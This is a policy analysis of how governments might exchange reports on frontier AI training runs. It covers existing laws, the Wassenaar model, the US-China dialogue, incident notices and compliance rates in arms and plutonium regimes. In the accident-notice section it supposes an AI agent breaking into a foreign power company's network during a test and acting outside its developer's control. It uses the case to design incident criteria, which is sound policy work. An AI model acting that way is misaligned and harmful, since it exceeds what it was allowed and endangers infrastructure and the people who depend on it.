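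If the company abandoned the model or kept it for its own use, there might be no report. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so internal use does not trigger a public report. Only large developers would have to send the quarterly summaries, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue would be exempt even if it was using a frontier model to automate its research.

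The EU's position on internal models is less clear. The Act is about models on the market and exempts research and development before they get there. Its preamble suggests that purely internal use generally falls outside the rules, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be covered. A developer that never intended to sell its model in Europe would have a decent argument for not reporting it.

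Once a company sells a model, officials may learn more about its internal use. Developers can follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Charnock and colleagues note that the code calls for a description of how the model is used, including to develop other models. Like SB 53, the code does not specify which details to give. It is also optional, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025.

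Military and intelligence projects fall almost entirely outside these schemes. The EU excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, China's measures apply to services offered to the public, and American states have little power over classified federal work. The government already knows about these projects because it is paying for them, but the official compiling the return may not be cleared to see the file, and the ministry that owns it will not want to share it. Governments should probably say openly that their returns exclude these projects, because some readers would otherwise assume they were covered.

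### Passing the information abroad

Even when an authority knows the right facts, it may not be free to share them. SB 53 lets California's emergency office or attorney general pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the list does not include foreign governments. The same clause does not mention the quarterly summaries of internal risks, which the office must keep to staff with a specific need to know, so it is doubtful whether California could send them even to Washington for inclusion in a national return.

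The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose companies' trade secrets without legal authorisation. Information from export licence applications is confidential, but the commerce secretary may release it in the national interest. An AI reporting law would need a similar exception. Under the June 2026 order, by contrast, developers provide access subject to nondisclosure and intellectual property protections.

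The EU's AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, but it already has a narrow exception suitable for disclosure between states. The Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators in other countries under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The Commission could plausibly reach such an agreement with Britain or Japan, but one with China would be much harder. A foreign ministry that reads returns for diplomatic purposes also may not count as a regulator.

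China's 2023 measures likewise forbid officials from disclosing commercial secrets they learn while supervising AI services or illegally providing them to others. This rule would probably not stop the central government from authorising a report to other states, but a provincial regulator could hardly send one on its own initiative.

The simplest solution is for governments to ask developers to agree in advance that a short list of facts, such as those in the specimen entry, may go to named foreign governments. Everything else would stay under the existing rules. A company that refused would create another gap, but its own government would know about it.

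### The Hiroshima reporting framework

Companies can also report directly to an international body rather than to governments. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has run such a scheme since February 2025 to monitor how companies apply a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI, which the G7 countries adopted in 2023 through their Hiroshima Process. Companies fill in a common questionnaire, the OECD publishes their answers, and companies are expected to update them every year.

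The first 20 organisations published reports in April 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies, but no leading Chinese developer. The questionnaire covers how organisations identify and manage risks, secure their systems, handle incidents, govern themselves, label AI-generated content, and invest in safety research and public benefits. The answers mostly describe company policies in prose. They do not list training runs, and a company can describe its whole approach without mentioning an unreleased model.

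The OECD analysed the first round in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025). It found that larger technology companies tended to have more developed methods for evaluating and managing risks, and that few other organisations used tools such as watermarks to mark AI-generated content. The OECD usefully compared what companies wrote about themselves, but did not test whether they followed their stated policies.

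The OECD's reporting framework shows that competitors will answer the same questions from an international body and let everyone read the results. They may have been willing partly because the questions allowed general answers. The OECD could add a page for training dates and FLOP ranges, and since companies would publish these themselves, no official would have to break a confidentiality rule. But companies could leave the page blank, and the framework would cover Chinese companies only if they chose to join.

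### Which states could file now

The next table compares the return with what the three main jurisdictions collect. "No general duty" means that developers have no general duty to report the fact, though officials might still learn it through an agreement, an investigation or a phone call.

| Part of the return | United States | European Union | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer and model | Public, for released models | Yes, for models on the EU market | Yes, for registered public services |
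| Runs in progress | No general duty | Yes, if the model is meant for the EU market | No general duty |
| Total computation | No general duty | Yes, above 10²⁵ FLOP | No general duty |
| Use in the developer's own research | Partly, through California's risk summaries | Partly, through the code of practice | No general duty |
| Weights sent abroad | No general duty | No general duty | Yes, for certain transfers |
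| Model access sold abroad | No general duty | No general duty | No general duty |
| Computing power rented abroad | Partly, under the November 2026 rule on chips | No general duty | No general duty |

The EU could fill in most of the training half today, but the Commission holds the information and does not automatically share it with national governments. To report Exemple IA's training run, France would have to get the figures from the Commission or the company. It would be simpler for the Commission to file one return for all 27 member states, if the other participants accepted an EU body in place of governments.

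The United States could confidently list its publicly released models but little else. It would need a federal statute, or a new executive order with a sound legal basis, to require developers to disclose the rest. In the meantime, it could ask the handful of companies that already have testing agreements to complete a one-page form. They would probably find this easier than preparing for an evaluation, and if they all agreed, the government could compile a reasonably full return within weeks.

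China could also compile a return quickly, since its regulators already have close contact with every major developer. It would need an instruction that defined training runs by size and covered models not offered as a public service, though not necessarily a new statute. Other governments would not see the files behind either the Chinese or the American return.

Britain has no equivalent reporting law. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers, so officials there probably know a lot about Google DeepMind's work but have no right to demand a list of its training runs. Most other Wassenaar members have no company near the frontier. They could report that they had nothing to disclose after checking with the operators of their largest data centres, though they might miss a foreign customer who had rented the chips.

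No government could yet properly complete the half of the report on access to models. Providers have the billing records, but no general rule in these jurisdictions requires them to total those records by model and country for a ministry. A voluntary scheme that began next year would therefore have to start with training runs, and the American government would need its companies' cooperation before it could promise to report even those.

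## Who would receive the reports, and how soon

Once a government had the figures on its own developers, it would have to decide which other governments should see them. Wassenaar offers little guidance on this choice, because its members report to each other about their dealings with outsiders, whereas in an AI exchange rival governments would be reporting to each other on their own developers.

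### Suppliers and rivals

Wassenaar members share an interest in reading each other's reports. If Germany and Japan both make a sensitive laser and both distrust a particular buyer, a German denial notice helps Japan avoid a bad sale. It also helps Germany, because otherwise a Japanese company might win the order that a German one had to turn down. Germany therefore has a reason to send the notice even if Japan never sends one back.

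Training reports lack this advantage. If the United States tells China that an American company has finished a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the United States gains only if China reports its own runs in return or becomes less likely to misjudge American plans. The exchange would depend on reciprocity from the start, and the leading state would usually disclose more than it learned. Notices about refused AI customers are closer to the Wassenaar pattern, at least when the customer is a criminal group that no government wants to supply.

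Wassenaar also has the wrong members for this purpose. China is not a member, so the American report would go to 41 governments but not to the one that most needs to read it. China could join only if all 42 members agreed. It has shown little enthusiasm for such groups, and in 2021 it sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution that many governments read as a criticism of them. Russia, as a member, would receive the American, British and French reports while probably having little to report itself, and it could block any change to the reporting form.

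Chinese experts have also objected to joining AI schemes designed by others. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who supports mutual exchange on incident reporting and model evaluation. But Cai warns that China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks defined by the United States alone. A form drafted in Vienna by a group without China would invite the same objection.

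### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China already have an official dialogue on AI, though it has produced more announcements than procedures. The first round was in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue lapsed when the American administration changed. Asia Society blames this mainly on staffing, since the diplomats and White House officials who ran it lacked the technical capacity to assess frontier models and had no authority over them.

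Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on artificial intelligence at their summit in Beijing on 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue without describing its scope, and Washington at first did not issue a matching statement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on the subject for the United States, expected talks within four to eight weeks. By July officials were planning them for September, before Xi's visit to Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

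On 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Bessent described it as a way to communicate, not a treaty. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, the Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion, although these are the issue Beijing has pressed most consistently to reopen.

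The US and China announced an agreement at the end of Xi's visit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical. They establish a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral channel for incidents. The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text calls it AI, although the White House had said that both leaders agreed to use the new term. The discrepancy is small, but it gives little encouragement to anyone hoping the two governments will agree on what counts as a training run.

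American officials also set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Bessent went into more detail in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first applies this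 to "any military decisions" and then only to major operations, which would leave out many decisions. The same article mentions no progress on the incident channel. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

| Subject | What the governments have agreed | What remains undefined in public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | Agenda, participants and timetable after November |
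| Incident channel | To set one up | What counts as an incident, how quickly to report it, who answers |
| Testing before release | Nothing firm (Bessent expected an exchange of methods) | Which methods, and between which agencies |
| Military use | To keep humans involved, by Bessent's account | Which decisions, and what "involved" means |
| Training runs | Nothing | Everything |

The last row is the important one for a six-monthly return, because an incident channel carries messages only when something goes wrong. A Chinese developer could complete the largest training run in history without an accident, and China would have nothing to send. A message might also concern a small, old model that had caused a serious incident. The channel may help the two governments through a crisis, but neither could use it to work out how advanced the other's AI was.

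A U.S.-China alert channel could make six-monthly reports easier to start, because each government would need somebody to receive the messages. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Finding the right office will be hard. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the agencies that understand frontier models are mostly not the ones with power. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation can interpret a FLOP total but cannot regulate anyone, while the Treasury has the president's confidence but only a small staff for AI. China has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier models.

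For now, trade negotiators on both sides do most of the coordinating, according to researchers at Fudan University. Their frequent meetings keep the two sides talking, but the researchers expect their role to pull the dialogue towards trade questions such as export controls. If the reports went through these negotiators, either side could easily start withholding them in a tariff dispute.

There is also a case for routine communication. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. Experience supports them. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon requested a secure call between the two defence chiefs, and China declined. A routine report every six months would at least give officials on each side a reason to know who their counterparts are.

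### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a wider agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 will adopt during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people can control AI systems and step in when something goes wrong; governments and the public learn about the risks; independent experts can check developers' work; and the technology is used for good and kept away from bad actors.

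The second guardrail is the closest to the return, but it covers disclosure by developers rather than between states. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that developers should be transparent about what they know and report incidents rapidly, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). If governments made this law, they would get some of the information they now lack, but they would still need a separate agreement to share it with each other.

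Burnham called the four principles the start of a conversation, and Britain's AI Security Institute was due to publish more detailed standards before the Miami summit. Unlike Wassenaar, the G20 includes both the United States and China. But it also includes Russia, it works by consensus, and Stan reports that the United States has asked it not to govern AI. Given these obstacles, any compact it agrees may well contain principles but no standard reporting form.

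### Choosing a forum

The small group in the last column below would consist of states that host frontier developers, most obviously the United States, China, Britain and France, and perhaps Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

| | Wassenaar | United States and China | Group of host states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readers | 42 governments, including Russia | Two | Perhaps four to ten |
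| China | Outside | Inside | Would have to agree to join |
| Who can block a change to the form | Any member | Either side | Depends on the rules |
| What exists already | Secretariat, electronic forms, confidentiality rules | A dialogue and an agreement to set up an incident channel | Nothing |
| Main gap | The second-largest AI power | Developers and data centres elsewhere | States that only use the models |

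A group of host states would provide the most complete information, because developers often train in one country and have their headquarters in another. It would also be the hardest to assemble. American allies would outnumber China, and China might reasonably suspect that they had already conferred among themselves. Cai also wants poorer countries to have a say in how the world governs AI, so China might object to an exclusive group even if it were a member.

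The group would also need a rule for admission. If any state could join by filing a return, a government with no large developers could file an empty one and read everyone else's. The group could instead admit only states that have reported at least one training run in the past two years. Membership would then depend on recent training and need no vote, though a state just below the threshold would have a reason to exaggerate.

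Two governments could start much sooner. They are also the pair most likely to act on a wrong guess about each other, which the reports are meant to make less likely. Each could respond to a missing report by withholding its own, a simpler and more credible penalty than any available to 42 states. But an arrangement with only two members would be fragile, because a dispute at one summit could end it. The United States could exchange a similar form with Britain and the EU separately, and the two exchanges could merge later if both lasted.

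The third premise's claim about recipients therefore fails for Wassenaar. It could hold for a US-China exchange only if both governments wanted one, and so far they have agreed to talk about incidents.

### Confidential or public

Wassenaar reports are confidential, but states could also publish their reports on AI. Governments already report many of the same kinds of weapons to the UN Register of Conventional Arms, which anyone can read.

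Confidentiality protects less in an AI exchange than it does in Wassenaar. When France reports an arms sale, secrecy mainly keeps the details from the buyer's neighbours and from competing companies. But a US report to China on a training run goes directly to the government the United States most worries about, so any fact that is safe to include is usually nearly safe to publish.

Publishing reports of unfinished training runs would tell a developer's domestic competitors when to expect its next model, and investors would trade on the news. Published figures could also create pressure that private ones do not. A foreign ministry might not react if it learned privately that a rival's largest run was three times the size of its own country's, but newspaper headlines about the gap would make it harder for politicians to leave the pace of development unchanged. Governments would probably report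 less if their reports had to be published.

Making the reports public would avoid much of the argument over which forum should receive them. States could read them without being admitted to a group, and none could veto another's publication. Researchers could compare the entries with their own estimates, and a company's staff would notice if their model was missing. A state could also start publishing without waiting for an agreement, and see who followed.

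The best choice depends on whether the developer has released the model. For a released model, governments could publish the dates, the countries involved and a range for the computation with little harm, since outsiders estimate these figures anyway. For an unreleased model, they could keep the entry confidential until release, or for two years if the developer never releases it. The confidential part would be short but would contain most of what the other governments did not already know.

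### How old the reports would be

A six-monthly report covers about 182 days. If officials file it L days after the period ends, other governments learn of an event between L and 182 + L days after it happens. The average delay is 91 + L days if events are spread evenly over the period.

The same numbers describe how out of date a reader's information is between returns. If each return arrives L days after the end of the period it covers, then on a random day the newest return covers events only up to a point between L and 182 + L days earlier. On average, the reader has no returns covering the last 91 + L days.

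The table applies this to four timetables. The first uses the 90-day deadline that GAO reported for Wassenaar's half-yearly figures on refusals. The last column shows how much the largest training runs would grow over the average delay if they grow 4.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates.

| Reporting period | Filed after | Average age | Greatest age | Growth in the largest runs over the average delay |
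| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 182 days | 90 days | 181 days | 272 days | 2.1-fold |
| 182 days | 30 days | 121 days | 212 days | 1.7-fold |
| 91 days | 30 days | about 76 days | 121 days | 1.4-fold |
| 30 days | 10 days | 25 days | 40 days | 1.1-fold |

Even the slowest timetable is tolerable for a general picture of how far a rival has got. The reader would know that the largest run might be about twice the size of the last one reported, and could allow for that. This uncertainty is no greater than the rounding in the sample entry, which gave the computation as 1 to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Without a report, a reader could be wrong by much more, particularly about a company that publishes nothing.

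The return is far too slow for news of particular models. Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026. At that rate, it would release about 15 more during the average delay on the slowest timetable, although several might come from the same training run. DeepSeek pre-trained its V3 model in less than two months, according to its technical report, so a developer could also start and finish a run of that length between two returns.

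For example, a training run by the invented French company Exemple IA crosses 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-August 2026. If the company releases the model in November and France files at the end of March 2027, other governments receive the entry seven and a half months after the crossing and more than four months after they could have tried the model themselves. Even if France filed on the day the reporting period closed, it would be too late to tell them before the release.

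Other governments would learn something new from the entry only if the company had kept the model to itself. This use is narrower than the proposal suggests, but it is valuable because a rival government would most like to know about the kind of model that a developer uses privately for months to speed up its own research.

Filing every month would reduce the delay, but with seven or eight qualifying runs worldwide in six months, most monthly reports would be blank. It would be more efficient for states to send a notice within two weeks of each run crossing the threshold, the deadline the EU already sets for developers.

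Governments should also keep the six-monthly return, because a government that files a blank one is stating that no run crossed the threshold. Without the return, a lack of notices could mean that there was no such run, that an official forgot to report it, or that the government had quietly stopped taking part. Wassenaar members already use both notices and six-monthly returns for sensitive dual-use goods.

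### Notice before the event

States can also report something before it happens, as several do with missile launches. In a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile from land or from a submarine. Russia took over the Soviet commitment. A notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile will come down, and stays valid for four days in case of delays. It goes through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, two offices that the countries staff at all hours.

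The 2002 Hague Code of Conduct extends the idea to more than 140 states. Like Wassenaar, it is only politically binding. Members promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets in advance, giving the general class of the vehicle, the launch window, the launch area and the direction of flight. They also promise to make yearly declarations about their missile and space policies. Austria distributes the information. China, North Korea, Iran and Pakistan have not joined.

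The 1988 bilateral agreement has a better record than the Hague Code. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in February 2023, it said it would continue to send launch notices under the 1988 agreement. In November 2024 it warned the United States about half an hour before firing a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine, though the agreement does not cover missiles of that type. Compliance with the Hague Code was patchier in its first decade. The United States sent no launch notices under it for years, and Russia suspended its own in 2008 in protest. In 2010 the United States said it would begin sending notices, but only for most of its long-range missile launches.

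China's behaviour is also a reason to start bilaterally. It stayed out of the Hague Code but signed a launch notification agreement with Russia in 2009. In September 2024 it gave the United States advance notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific, without a standing agreement to do so.

These schemes have two advantages that AI reporting would lack. Early-warning satellites can see a large missile launch, so a missing notice is obvious. The sender also has an urgent reason to give notice, because a missile test, unlike a training run, might be mistaken for an attack, and the other side would have only minutes to decide how to respond.

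Advance notice of training would still be feasible, since developers reserve computing power long before they start. A government could report that a developer planned to begin a run above 10²⁶ FLOP within the next month. This would remove the delay and let rivals ask about the run while the developer could still change its plans. But developers also change their plans for their own reasons, so some notices would describe runs that never happened. Advance notice would also reveal a developer's schedule when competitors could make most use of it.

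The case for advance notice is stronger when a developer plans to release a model that is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. Other governments would want time to repair their systems, and a month's notice would help them far more than a day's. The notice could give the expected release date and the type of risk without describing how the developer trained the model. Publishing a model's weights would warrant the longest notice, because the developer can't withdraw them if something goes wrong.

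### Notice after an accident

Accident notices are meant to let other states protect themselves and to keep them from assuming the worst. Governments negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within months of the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, which the Soviet Union had acknowledged only after Swedish monitors detected the radiation. The convention is legally binding and requires members to promptly report the nature, time and location of any accident that could release significant radiation across a border.

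AI incidents could cause similar confusion. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, whom *China-US launch AI dialogue* also quotes, warns that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by another. If an American developer's agent broke into a Chinese power company's network during a test, a message from Washington could matter a great deal, but it would have to come within hours, so a periodic report could not replace it.

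Deciding what to report is the difficult part. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. The two countries had agreed in 2005 to give each other three days' notice of ballistic missile tests, but the agreement did not cover cruise missiles or accidents involving them, and India did not acknowledge the launch until two days later. The American and Chinese governments could face a similar problem if their first AI incident is of a kind they did not have in mind in September.

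An overly broad definition would also fail. Burnham told the parliamentary committee that Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. If each of those set off an international alert, the officials receiving the alerts would soon stop treating them as urgent.

The World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks suggest a way to draw the line. Officials ask whether an outbreak is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the organisation within 24 hours. For AI, officials could ask:

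- Did the system cause serious harm, or come close to it?
- Did it act outside its developer's control?
- Did it affect another country, or could it still do so?
- Could another government mistake the event for an attack?

Answering yes to two of the questions would again require an alert. A criminal using a chatbot to write fraudulent emails to people in the same country would not meet that threshold, but the agent in the power company's network would, because at least three of the answers would be yes.

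Even with a good definition, the responsible government may not know about the incident. The operator of a nuclear plant is usually the first to learn of an accident, but the victim is often the first to notice an AI-assisted attack. In late November British officials were investigating an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that they suspected AI tools had made possible. If the attackers had used an open-weight model on their own computers, neither its developer nor the developer's government would have had any record of its use. An incident channel should therefore let the victim's government ask questions as well as receive warnings, and set a deadline for the other government to answer.

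## How many states report when nothing compels them

Outsiders cannot count the reports that states file under Wassenaar, so the best evidence on whether states report without compulsion comes from similar schemes that publish their numbers. The large ones get reports from between 30% and 70% of the states they ask. For AI, it matters more which states report, and why one of them stops, than what the overall share is.

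### Duties and penalties

Reporting can be voluntary, politically binding or legally binding. A government that ignores a voluntary request breaks no promise. Failing to report under a politically binding arrangement, such as Wassenaar, breaks a promise but no law. A legally binding duty is part of a treaty that the state has ratified. In *Insights from Reporting on Conventional Arms Control*, Nicolin, Holtom and García García (2025) point out that treaties usually require reports, while political agreements usually request, invite or encourage them.

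A state can have a legal duty to report and still face no penalty for failing to file. Under the EU's AI Act, developers have a legal duty, and the Commission can fine those that ignore it. Governments face no comparable penalty under any of the schemes below, including the one that legally requires them to report.

| Scheme | Kind of duty | States that filed | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arms Trade Treaty: arms exports and imports in 2024 | Legal | 78 of 113 | 69% |
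| UN small arms programme: measures taken in 2022 and 2023 | Political | 100 of 193 | 52% |
| Biological Weapons Convention: laboratories and related activities | Political | Roughly half of members | About 50% |
| UN Register of Conventional Arms: 2024 round | Voluntary | 65 of 193 | 34% |
| UN military spending reports: 2024 round | Voluntary | 57 of 193 | 30% |
| Civil plutonium: stocks at the end of 2024 | Political | 8 of 9 | 89% |

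Among the large schemes, reporting is best where states have a legal duty to report. But this comparison overstates the effect of the law, because states chose to join the Arms Trade Treaty and the keener ones presumably did, whereas the UN asks all its members to report to the Register, whether they care about it or not. The plutonium scheme has the highest share of states reporting without any legal duty, though with only nine states, one missing report changes the figure by 11 points.

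### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty came into force in 2014 and had 118 members by August 2026. Each must report its arms exports and imports for the previous calendar year by 31 May, but may leave out commercially sensitive or national security information. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026), a presentation by the treaty's secretariat, gives the most recent figures. By late August 2026, the secretariat had received 87% of the reports due for 2015, 69% for 2024 and 61% (70 of 115) for 2025.

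Most of this apparent steep decline comes from the way the secretariat counts. Governments often file months or years late, so the reports for 2015 have had ten more years to arrive than the reports for 2025. A fair comparison uses the share received by each year's summer conference, about three months after the deadline.

| Year covered | Reports due | Received by the first conference | Received by August 2026 |
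| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 61 | 72% | 87% |
| 2016 | 75 | 63% | 79% |
| 2018 | 92 | 60% | 78% |
| 2020 | 105 | 54% | 75% |
| 2022 | 110 | 58% | 73% |
| 2023 | 112 | 57% | 72% |
| 2024 | 113 | 64% | 69% |
| 2025 | 115 | 61% | 61% |

Measured this way, reporting fell sharply in the treaty's first few years and has stayed flat or improved slightly since. The first count for 2025 was higher than the first count for 2018. The 2018 figure has since risen to 78%.

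New members explain much of the early fall. According to the *Working Group on Transparency and Reporting Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026), a paper for the treaty's annual conference, the rate for 2024 was 68% in March 2026, but 83% among the 61 states that had been due to report from the start. About 51 of those 61 states had reported, compared with about 26, or half, of the 52 that joined the exchange later.

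Stohl and Bramlett (2025), in *Ten Years of ATT Reporting*, found the same split between habitual reporters and habitual absentees. Of the 53 states that reported for 2015, 49 also reported for 2023, while 23 of the 113 states due to report had never filed. In October 2025, 41 reports for 2024 were still missing, and 26 of the absent states were least developed countries, small island states or both. Many of them probably lack the staff. France, one of the world's largest arms exporters, does not have that excuse but was also among the 41, whereas China had filed on time.

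Governments that do report are often late. Only 41% of the reports due for 2025 arrived on time, not much better than the 36% that American auditors found for Wassenaar's denial notices in its early years. States have also become more secretive, withholding 30% of their reports from the public for 2025, up from 8% in the first year. About 50 reports were therefore public for each of those years, although the number due nearly doubled. The ATT Monitor's *The 2026 Report* (2026) found that a smaller proportion of members submitted meaningfully transparent reports for 2024 than for any earlier year.

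### The UN Register and production at home

Every year the UN asks all its members to report their arms transfers to the UN Register of Conventional Arms. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026) quotes the resolution in which the General Assembly "calls upon" states to send the data, with universal participation as the goal. Participation has never come close to universal in a single year. The office counts 175 states that have reported at least once since the Register began in 1991. More than a hundred reported in a typical year in the early 2000s. The office's yearbook gives 74 for 2023 and 65 for 2024.

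Late returns also distort these totals. States filed 65 returns in 2024 for transfers made in 2023, but by August 2026 Nijs counted about 72 for 2023. The count for 2025 had also reached about 72 by then, so the long decline may have stopped.

The Register has an optional section where states may report their military holdings and the weapons they bought from their own factories. This is the closest any of these arms schemes comes to a list of AI training runs. The UN office does not appear to publish a count of the states that fill it in, though the individual returns are public and a researcher could count them. Expert groups reviewed the Register several times in the 1990s and 2000s but never agreed to give this section the same status as the section on transfers.

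The disagreement was partly about fairness. A country that imports its tanks reveals nearly all of them in the Register, while a country that builds its own can reveal almost none. An AI scheme that made export reports compulsory and training reports optional would be unfair in the same way. Countries that develop frontier models would list some sales but could withhold the training information their rivals most wanted. States that want training reports should make them part of the basic commitment from the beginning, because the Register's history suggests that adding them later is hard.

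### Biological declarations

Since 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged yearly declarations about high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease at home. In 1991 they added vaccine factories and past weapons programmes, among other things. The convention is a treaty, but members agreed on the declarations separately at their review conferences, so the duty to file them is political rather than legal.

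For most of the history of the Biological Weapons Convention's annual declarations, fewer than half of the members filed in a given year. The share rose to a little over half in the early 2020s. This is disappointing, since governments mostly have to describe facilities they already regulate. But some of the most important states do file. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says China has filed every year since 1988. The filing rate doesn't measure accuracy, however, and the Soviet Union filed declarations that turned out to be false.

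### The plutonium declarations

The closest precedent for the training half of an AI report is an exchange of information about civil plutonium, which countries separate from the spent fuel of power reactors and could use in weapons. In late 1997, nine states told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that they would follow common guidelines for managing it, which include publishing their holdings every year. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* lists the nine states as Belgium, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland, Britain and the United States.

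The exchange has several features that a similar exchange on AI would need. The group is small and includes rivals. Each state uses a standard form to report a few numbers about its own stocks rather than its trade, and no treaty requires it to do so. The exchange worked for about twenty years, until China stopped reporting.

China sent its last return on 18 September 2017, giving its holdings at the end of 2016. The IAEA published it as *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017). SIPRI dates the end of Chinese reporting to 2016, which is the year of the last figures, not of the last filing. The first missing return is the one for the end of 2017, which the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2017 civilian plutonium declarations submitted to IAEA* (2018, later updated) still listed as missing in December 2019. By 2 March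 2026 China had missed eight returns in a row, according to the panel's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026).

China has not publicly explained the missing returns. Al Jazeera's *Concerns grow over China nuclear reactors shrouded in mystery* reports that the China Atomic Energy Authority, which files the returns, and three other Chinese bodies did not answer its reporters' questions in 2021. The nearest thing to an official view is a general argument by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in its April 2026 report, *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. The ministry argues that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and suit each country's conditions, and that the wrong kind can undermine stability. That argument does not mention the missing returns.

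China's declared plutonium stock was only 13.8 kg at the end of 2010, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries* profile, and 40.9 kg at the end of 2016. *Analyzing China's Plutonium Holdings* (Kobayashi, 2025) reports that a pilot plant for separating plutonium probably began full operation in about 2019, and that China was building two more plants and two fast breeder reactors, a type that can produce plutonium well suited to weapons. China therefore reported while its stock was very small, and stopped shortly before its reports would have revealed much more. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that it stopped for this reason.

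China's silence raised suspicions about its plutonium. Al Jazeera quotes an estimate by several non-proliferation experts that China could "conservatively" make 1,270 nuclear weapons by 2030 from the programme's plutonium. The estimate was not evidence that China intended to do so, but China had stopped publishing the figures that might have eased concern. Kobayashi gives the diversion of civil plutonium as one of three possible reasons why estimates of China's plutonium stock have stayed level while its warheads have increased, but adds that diversion would badly damage China's credibility. These suspicions have evidently not been enough to make China resume reporting.

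The other eight states kept reporting. Russia filed for 2024 despite the war in Ukraine, declaring 66.1 tonnes. The United States missed its return for 2023, but its next one included some of the missing figures.

Readers may also take a long time to recognise a lapse. Delays of up to a year are fairly normal among the nine, so China's silence did not clearly stand out at first. Conversely, the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Civilian plutonium declarations for 2023* (2025) listed the British return as missing in March 2025, although Britain had filed it the previous September. The IAEA did not publish it until June 2025. An AI exchange could easily avoid this confusion if whoever collects the returns announced each one on the day it arrived, even if the contents stayed secret.

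### Headcounts and coverage

These low percentages may matter less than they appear to, because most of the missing states have little to report. In 2024 only about a third of UN members filed with the Register, but the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs estimates that the Register captures about 90% of the global arms trade by volume, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently.

Members of the Arms Trade Treaty report at about twice the Register's rate, but SIPRI notes that key suppliers and recipients remain outside the treaty. The United States signed it and then announced that it would not join, and Russia never signed. *Status of Participation* (Solmirano 2026) counts 52 states that have neither joined nor signed. The Register is a better guide to where the world's weapons are going, despite its lower reporting rate.

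The coverage argument is right about arms, and at first it seems encouraging for AI, where even fewer states matter. Reports from the United States and China alone could cover nearly all frontier training, and it would hardly matter if 150 other states never replied.

But concentration also makes the exchange fragile. Suppose ten states take part, and they have eight reportable runs in one half-year: five American, two Chinese and one French. If China stops filing, nine of the ten states still report, and they account for six of the eight runs. Both shares are high, but American officials already know about the five American runs, so the number they learn about from other governments drops from three to one. If the United States then stops too, eight of the ten states still file, but they report only one run between them.

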